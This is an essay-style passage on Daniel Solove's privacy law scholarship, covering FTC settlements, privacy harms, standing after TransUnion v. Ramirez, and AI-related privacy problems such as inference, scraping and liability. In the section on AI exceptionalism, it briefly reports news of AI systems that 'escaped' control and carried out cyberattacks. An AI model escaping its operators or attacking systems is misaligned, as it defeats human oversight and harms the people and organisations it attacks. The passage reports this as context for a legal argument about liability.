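Solove and Hartzog's first major article together, "The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy" (2014), tried to explain why companies paid so much attention to an agency that hardly ever took a privacy case to judgment. The FTC normally publishes a complaint describing what a company did wrong, along with a settlement in which the company promises to change without admitting liability. The settlement binds only that company, but privacy lawyers study each new one to predict what the agency will object to next, and the FTC has tried to keep its complaints consistent. Solove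 and Hartzog argued that the settlements therefore work like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case.

Reading the settlements this way, they found that the FTC had gone well beyond punishing broken promises. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data and then rewrote its policy to allow sharing. The agency objected to applying the new policy to data collected under the old one. In 2009 it acted against Sears over software that tracked nearly everything its users did online. Sears had disclosed the tracking deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC still called this deceptive, so a company could now get into trouble even if its fine print was accurate.

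A settlement shows what a company would accept to end a case, which may differ from what a court would have ordered. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power to police data security in a case against the Wyndham hotel group. The court thought the agency's earlier complaints had helped to give Wyndham fair warning, but it found the settlement orders of little use for working out what the law required. Solove and Hartzog were right about how lawyers behave, but the orders carry less weight in court than precedents do. Solove has also become more critical of what the FTC achieved, and now says that by enforcing privacy notices the agency gave notice and choice "a thin veneer of legitimacy".

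*Breached!* (2022) applied a similar concern to data security. Its main example is the 2013 attack on Target, an American retail chain. The hackers sent a deceptive email to a heating and refrigeration contractor, stole the login it used for Target's systems, and planted software that copied the details of about 40 million payment cards from the shop tills. Target's expensive monitoring tools raised alarms, but its staff did not act in time.

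Solove and Hartzog argue that the law concentrates too much on the company that suffers the breach. That company has to notify its customers, and it may then face an FTC case and lawsuits. By then the data is gone, and a letter does little to help the customer. Others who made the attack easier, such as firms that sell insecure software and devices, often pay nothing. Solove and Hartzog want the law to spread responsibility among them and to plan for ordinary human error, since somebody in a large organisation will eventually click on a bad link. Target is a good example of human error and of a weak contractor. It is less useful as evidence that the law should go easier on the breached company, because Target had warnings and missed them.

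Customers might also enforce a privacy notice themselves by suing for breach of contract, but this has rarely worked. Companies began posting notices in the 1990s to reassure online shoppers, and kept them separate from their terms of service. In *Privacy as Contract?* (2026), Hartzog and Solove find few cases, considering how common the notices are, and inconsistent results. As best they can tell, the promises in a notice generally don't bind a company unless its terms of service incorporate the notice. But they also report that most companies now include a sentence that does this. If courts took those sentences at face value, the exception might cover most notices.

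Scholars disagree about whether courts treat privacy policies as contracts. A team working on an American Law Institute restatement of consumer contract law reported that courts typically do. Gregory Klass, a contract law scholar, reread the decisions and found little support for this, and a second group that checked his readings agreed with him.

Hartzog and Solove don't want courts to treat privacy notices as contracts. A company writes its own notice, so it can give itself broad permission to use data, and contract law would then treat customers as having agreed to terms they never read. In *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, Kar and Yu (2025) think the problem is how courts have come to apply contract law. They propose a method for separating a privacy policy's enforceable terms from boilerplate that binds nobody. If courts adopted it, companies could rely on much less of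 their fine print, and part of Hartzog and Solove's objection would no longer apply. But customers would still have to prove a loss, and contract claims over privacy have often failed on that point.

### Harm

Solove has worked on that difficulty with Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia known for her writing on online harassment. Their article "Risk and Anxiety" (2018) dealt with data breaches. Most people whose data has leaked can show only a higher risk of fraud and their worry about it, and most courts had dismissed such claims as speculative. Solove and Citron argued that courts accept risk and fear as injuries in other cases, such as when a doctor's late diagnosis lowers a patient's chance of survival. The comparison is weaker on causation, because a patient knows which doctor missed the illness, but a fraud victim whose data has leaked several times may not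 know which breach led to the fraud.

In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) extended the argument to privacy violations in general and sorted the harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. These are the injuries that can follow from the practices listed in Solove's 2006 taxonomy, and one practice can cause several. A data broker called Docusearch sold Amy Boyer's work address to a stalker, who went there and killed her. If she had found out about the sale and escaped, she would still have suffered the psychological harm of living in fear, and might have changed jobs.

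Courts readily accept physical injury and financial loss, however small, but are inconsistent about other kinds of harm. Citron and Solove's best evidence comes from lawsuits over unwanted calls to mobile phones. Some courts let these suits proceed because the calls used up prepaid minutes and a little battery power. The plaintiffs' real complaint is the disturbance, but they have to describe it as a tangible loss to get a hearing.

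Citron and Solove also ask whether a court needs to find harm at all. It must when a lawsuit is meant to compensate someone, because it has to know how much to award. Other lawsuits are meant to deter. A violation that wastes a few minutes of time for each of a million people is not worth suing over individually, and agencies can bring only a handful of cases a year. Congress therefore wrote minimum payments into several privacy statutes, starting at $100 for a wilful breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, to give people a reason to sue. The Supreme Court has made these provisions much harder to use.

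It did so mainly through standing, the rule that a person must show a concrete injury before a federal court will hear the case. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court held that a breach of the credit reporting statute was not always enough to show one. Lower courts then disagreed about what was enough. In cases where employers had allegedly failed to give job applicants copies of the reports used against them, one appeals court found an injury and another did not.

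*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) began when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, which matched his name to one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and refused to sell to him. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

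The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that 1,853 of them had standing to sue over the inaccurate files and the other 6,332 did not. TransUnion had sent the first group's reports to businesses during the period covered by the case. The majority asked whether each group's injury had a "close relationship" to one that courts have traditionally recognised. It compared the false alerts to defamation, which requires communicating the falsehood to another person. It likened the alerts that had stayed in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The majority accepted that a risk of future harm can justify an order to stop a practice, but held that the risk can't support damages unless the harm occurs or the risk itself causes another injury. The 6,332 had not shown that they even knew about the alerts. The majority added that Congress can't let uninjured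 people sue merely to make companies obey the law, because that job belongs to the executive branch.

Citron and Solove criticised the decision in a 2021 essay and again in *Privacy Harms*. They object that the Court gave no measure of how close the relationship must be, and that the tradition it relied on has kept changing. They agree with Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in dissent that courts historically let people sue over a violation of their private rights without proof of damage. In their view, the majority made a choice that belonged to Congress, which had given consumers the right to sue.

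The desk drawer is a poor comparison, because a credit bureau compiles files to sell their contents. Counting people's ignorance of a file against them is also odd when the file lists them as possible terrorists. They are in much the same position as Kafka's Josef K., which the Court's test does not obviously take into account. The majority's worry about private enforcement is stronger. An official can decide that an error nobody saw isn't worth tens of millions of dollars, while a lawyer paid from the award has every reason to pursue it. But Congress had seen the same trade-off and chosen to allow the lawsuits.

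Citron and Solove predicted that courts applying the test would reach "wildly different conclusions". Decisions since then have been mixed, but people whose data has reached criminals have often won standing. One appeals court allowed a claim in 2022 by a woman whose employer's stolen files had appeared on the dark web, and another allowed one in 2023 by a former employee whose Social Security number had leaked. Claims about companies quietly sharing or recording data have done worse. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected a man's complaint that a debt collector had passed his details to a mailing firm, because the public never saw them. In 2025 the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected a claim by a woman who objected to software that recorded her movements on a pet supplies website.

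These rulings bind only federal courts. State courts generally don't require standing in this form, and the credit reporting statute lets people sue there too. Thomas pointed out that the victory might therefore do TransUnion little good, since a later class of people in the same position as the 6,332 could bring the same federal claim in state court.

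## How his work came to address AI

TransUnion's check on Sergio Ramirez was crude, and much of Solove's writing since 2024 is about programs that find far subtler patterns in far more data. His 2001 article on Kafka was already about computer profiles, so this work continued an earlier subject. His fullest account is *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in the *Florida Law Review* in 2025. It describes AI as "the future that has long been predicted" for privacy.

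### From databases to predictions

Solove wrote two articles on automated decisions with the legal scholar Hideyuki Matsumi. "AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans" (2024) responds to the argument that algorithms should take over decisions because humans are biased and inconsistent. Solove and Matsumi agree that humans have these flaws, but they think that using an algorithm changes the decision itself, because algorithms favour what can be counted. A hiring program might register a two-year gap in an applicant's career but not the reason for it. In *The Digital Person*, Solove had made a similar complaint about database profiles. On his blog, he writes that human lives are much harder to reduce to numbers than the weather.

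"The Prediction Society" (2025) deals with forecasts of what people will do, such as repay a loan or commit another crime. These forecasts are based on the assumption that the past will repeat itself and that people who are alike in some ways will be alike in others. Solove illustrates the danger with a 2016 Wisconsin case. A program called COMPAS had rated a defendant named Loomis as likely to reoffend, and he received a longer sentence. He objected that the rating came from data about other people, and the program's maker refused to explain how it worked. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge because the judge had been free to ignore the rating.

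Privacy laws usually deal with bad data by letting people correct it, but Loomis could hardly prove that he would not commit a crime in the future. A forecast is neither true nor false when a judge relies on it, so this problem goes beyond Solove's taxonomy. The closest problem in the taxonomy is distortion, which involves false or misleading information.

He returned to Kafka with Hartzog in "Kafka in the Age of AI" (2024), which combines his earlier comparison with his criticism of privacy self-management. In 2001 he was mainly interested in Kafka's officials, while the 2024 paper focuses more on the people who submit to them without being forced and then blame themselves. Solove and Hartzog expect people to give up control of their data in the same way, even after clear warnings. Hartzog's alternative, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of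 AI* (2024), is a "societal structure model" that puts obligations on companies.

The two also wrote "The Great Scrape" (2025), about scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, usually without the consent of the people the data describes. The paper extends Solove's earlier criticism of the "secrecy paradigm" to personal data that anyone can find online.

*On Privacy and Technology*, Solove's short book for general readers, came out in February 2025. In it, he argues that the law can keep up with AI, but only if it stops expecting individuals to protect themselves and holds the people who create and use technology accountable. As political support for regulating technology fell, he wrote that "we need more regulation, not less". He was also worried about the government's own use of data, and in the Tech Policy Press interview *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology, and the Rule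 of Law*, he cited attempts by Elon Musk's DOGE team to gather personal data from federal agencies as a sign that American privacy law was inadequate.

### What goes into an AI system and what comes out

In "Artificial Intelligence and Privacy", Solove starts with the data that companies use to build AI, much of which comes from scraping. Clearview AI, for example, copied billions of photographs from social media and other sites, without asking the people in them, to build a facial recognition tool for the police. Scraping of this kind violates nearly every common privacy principle, including notice, a stated purpose and a chance to correct mistakes. But American law often permits it, because many statutes exempt "publicly available" information. California, Utah and Virginia define that term broadly, while Colorado limits it to government records and what people have made public themselves.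 The GDPR has no such general exemption.

Solove wants the law to protect information that is scattered or hard to find, even if anyone could in theory look it up. He would also require websites to guard against scraping, since letting a stranger take millions of profiles has the same result as handing them over. He admits that strict limits would have drawbacks. Journalists scrape data to investigate technology companies, and start-ups need outside data because they don't have a billion users to ask for consent. When LinkedIn blocked a smaller firm, hiQ, from copying its members' profiles, a court initially sided with hiQ because the block looked anti-competitive. Solove thinks the court was wrong, but he accepts that large companies would gain a great advantage if each company could use only the data it already had. He says a compromise will be hard to find and doesn't propose one.

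Companies also train AI on their own customers' data, often with only nominal consent. In 2023 the video-calling company Zoom adopted terms under which users agreed to let it use some of their data for any purpose, including AI training. It backed down after the public noticed. Asking clearly for consent would help only a little, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can tell people what they are agreeing to.

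The outputs of AI systems raise further problems. These systems infer facts that people never disclosed, and they help to make decisions about jobs and prison sentences. They also produce false statements and fake images. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, once invented a sexual harassment allegation against a real professor. The security expert Bruce Schneier has pointed out that AI changes surveillance too. Recording people's conversations has long been easy, but there were never enough people to listen to the recordings, and AI removes that limit.

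Solove regards most of these as old problems made worse, although he accepts that a large enough change in degree can call for different law. Orin Kerr has argued that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts police searches, covers how the police obtain a message and not how they work out its meaning. If it covered both, he argues, they might need a warrant to decipher bad handwriting. Solove agrees about the handwriting but thinks AI can extract so much from data the police already hold that Kerr's rule can't be absolute. He compares the difficulty of drawing a line to that of deciding how many grains of sand make a heap, and judges would still have to draw it themselves.

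He concludes from all this that the individual control model is "doomed". Reading every privacy notice would already take a person more than 200 hours a year, by one estimate he cites. To judge the risks of AI, that person would also have to understand the algorithm and examine the training data, which contains other people's private information. Even the rights that work are too limited. Someone can correct an error in a credit report but has no say in how the credit bureau turns the report into a score.

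Because Solove thinks individuals can't judge AI, he would move the burden to companies, through duties to avoid harm and penalties when they fail. He considers the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier systems, a step in the right direction. He is less happy that most laws let companies assess their own risks, which he compares to asking a fox about the danger to the chickens. Relying on regulators to judge AI does need some defence, because they face the same complicated algorithms as individuals. But an agency can hire experts, demand internal documents and check how a system treats thousands of people, none of which a single customer can do.

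### The Target pregnancy prediction

Inference means deriving new facts about a person from data that doesn't state them. Solove's favourite example dates from 2012, when the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that Target had built an algorithm to identify pregnant customers early, so that it could win their business before they started buying baby products. The algorithm relied on purchases such as unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins. One father complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was receiving, and later learned that she was pregnant. Solove (2026) uses the case in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* to show how the usual legal protections fail.

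A privacy notice would have told the daughter that Target recorded what she bought. It would not have mentioned pregnancy, because Target never collected that fact. The company could add that it draws conclusions from purchases, but this would not tell her which conclusions. Often the company can't name them in advance, because these algorithms are valuable for finding patterns that nobody expected.

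Consent fails for the same reason. Whether she consents silently or expressly, she agrees only to a record of her soap and lotion purchases. To protect herself, she would have to know that buying unscented lotion, rather than scented, could reveal her pregnancy. Keeping quiet about the pregnancy would not help, because Target learned the pattern from other customers.

Many laws have stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. If such a law doesn't cover inferences, Target can avoid the rules by inferring a customer's pregnancy from ordinary purchases. If the law also covers data that could reveal something sensitive, purchases of lotion and cotton balls become health data, and the sensitive category soon includes nearly everything. Solove cites a review of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits including income, politics,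 health and religion. Some results are modest. One study predicted drug use from Facebook "likes" with 65% accuracy, which leaves many people wrongly labelled, and companies may still act on those labels.

Lawmakers have mostly responded by adding to the list. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) criticises states for adding neural data, which comes from measuring the brain or nervous system. Panellists quoted by StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, complained that inferences often fall outside both the sensitive-data rules and people's right to have their data deleted.

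In 2025, Solove supported a compromise between the two bad options, in which the law could treat the pregnancy prediction as sensitive data from the moment Target makes it, but not the lotion purchases behind it. This rule would have covered Target, which was deliberately looking for pregnant women. It would work less well against an advertising system that learns to show cots to people who buy unscented lotion and never labels anyone pregnant. A shop that had to ask permission to keep the prediction would also reveal that it had made one.

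Solove argued in "Data Is What Data Does" (2024) that the law should regulate data according to its use and the harm or risk it creates. Sending a customer nappy coupons because she is predicted to be pregnant would then matter less than selling that prediction to an employer. But one father learned of his daughter's pregnancy from such advertisements, so a regulator who assumed coupons were harmless would have missed that harm.

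### Two meanings of AI exceptionalism

In "Artificial Intelligence and Privacy", Solove warned against "AI exceptionalism", treating AI as so unusual that people fail to recognise familiar privacy problems in it. Lawmakers who make this mistake may pass a special AI statute and leave ordinary privacy law as it is. He compared this to adding a storey to a building with bad foundations. He didn't oppose all new AI laws, and he accepted that some features of AI need particular attention.

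Solove (2026) used the word differently that October in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, where he complains that the law gives AI "a special exceptionalism" by excusing it from rules that cover almost everything else. He was responding to news that AI systems had "escaped" and carried out cyberattacks. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper is strictly liable, meaning the keeper must pay even after taking every precaution. He thought the companies that build AI, not the AI itself, should be liable in the same way. He was particularly angry that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had warned investors in its stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

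In both complaints, Solove wants lawmakers to start from the law that applies to everything else. He objected in 2025 to what he saw as a mistaken diagnosis and in 2026 to an exemption he thought undeserved. Like the first complaint, the second had appeared in his earlier work. He had told policymakers in *On Privacy and Technology* to stop treating technology differently, and in the 2025 article he criticised Section 230, the statute that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

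But he overstates how much AI escapes the law. Ordinary negligence law applies to AI companies, and his own article describes privacy statutes that already cover some of what they do. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues more narrowly in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies are asking for exemptions, including immunity from laws against collusion and a bar on state regulation. Solove gives a better example of an existing gap, a practice he calls "botwashing", in *The Absurd Discourse of AI* (2026), his satire on the industry. A company that can't offer legal or medical help without a licence builds a chatbot to do it, and blames the bot if something goes wrong.

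The tiger comparison is also weaker when several parties are involved. A tiger has one keeper, but one company may develop an AI model, a second may build it into a product, and a customer may use the product for something neither company intended. Solove says creators and users should both be responsible, but strict liability doesn't settle how to divide the damages between them.

### His proposals and the objections to them

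Solove took the case for corporate duties to a wider audience in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2026, with *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age*. He wants the law to treat technology companies more like food and drug companies. Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026) lists his proposals:

- rigorous data minimisation, so that companies collect and keep only the data they need
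- fiduciary duties, which would require companies to put people's interests first, as a trustee must
- liability for negligent or reckless design
- liability for algorithms that cause harm
- review of new technologies by several groups with a stake in them

The fiduciary duties resemble the duty of loyalty in "Murky Consent", and the GDPR already requires data minimisation. The liability rules would change more for American companies, but plaintiffs would face the difficulty he and Citron described in "Privacy Harms". A woman whose pregnancy a shop has predicted may still have to convince a federal court that she suffered a concrete injury. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that collecting less data doesn't guarantee a company knows less if its AI can infer the rest, and that it isn't clear how anyone would audit those inferences.

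Eric Goldman's objection to privacy agencies working outside their expertise applies to these rules too. At the start of the 2025 article, Solove quotes Goldman's warning about experts leaving "their swimlanes" and replies that better privacy law would do much to solve AI's privacy problems. This reply is convincing for scraping and inference, since privacy lawyers have dealt with the collection and combination of personal data for decades. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks or catastrophic accidents, which Solove was writing about a year later.

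The article also contains small technical errors of the kind Goldman might expect. Solove dates ChatGPT's public release to 2021 instead of November 2022, and he calls the layers of a neural network "nodes", which are the units inside each layer. Neither error affects his legal argument. In November 2026, in *How AI Relates to Privacy*, he and the consultant Amy Worley discussed a more practical answer, which was to bring privacy, security and AI work together. Worley said she had felt unable to advise fully on privacy until she had also trained in security. Her experience supports both Solove's view that the fields overlap and Goldman's view that training in privacy is not enough.

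Technology companies and their supporters more often object that regulation stifles innovation. Solove replies that milk and cars have to meet safety standards, yet companies still make and improve them, and buyers don't have to test the milk or inspect the brakes themselves. These examples refute the claim that safety rules and innovation can't coexist. But milk can be tested for bacteria and cars can be crash-tested because testers know fairly well what a safe product should do. Solove himself quotes three scholars, Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo, who think it nearly impossible to assess the risks of general-purpose AI meaningfully. He also concedes that reviewing AI before release could come close to a licensing system and slow innovation, while reviewing it afterwards might be too late to prevent harm.

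Liability avoids the waiting period, because a company can release its product and pay for any damage later. That may be a good compromise for ordinary harms. It is less useful against the disasters in Anthropic's filing, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns and that no insurer will cover. Solove's example of tigers points to a stricter remedy, since Congress banned most private ownership of them rather than relying on lawsuits against owners.

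### Whether the argument depends on AI being unintelligent

In the 2025 article, Solove described AI as a new brand name for machine learning. He noted that researchers had published the basic ideas behind neural networks in 1943, and that the amount of data and computing power had changed since then. He wrote that none of today's AI "is actually intelligent" and that it is essentially mathematics plus data. He made a similar argument in September 2026 in his review of Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, calling AI a tool under people's control and saying that talk of an uncontrollable monster hides the people responsible (Solove, 2026).

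The history is right, but the description is out of date. By late 2026, AI models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and finishing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The word "rebranded" no longer conveys much about what the systems can do, though someone can still deny that this is intelligence in the human sense.

Most of his legal argument doesn't need the claim. A more capable system will infer more from a shopping list, which makes notice and consent even weaker. Responsibility doesn't depend on the claim either. Solove wrote in 2025 that a truly intelligent machine might deserve some legal recognition and bear responsibility for its acts, whereas today's AI is "just a tool". But employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though employees aren't tools. His tiger comparison is therefore better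 than his tool comparison. The law holds a tiger's keeper strictly liable because the tiger has a will of its own and the keeper can't fully control it.

Solove's work with Matsumi depends more on what AI can't do. Their criticism that algorithms favour quantifiable information fits a scoring program like COMPAS, but it fits a language model less well, because an employer can give the model an applicant's own explanation of a two-year gap in her career. The model may still be biased against her, and she may have no way to find out how much her explanation affected the result.
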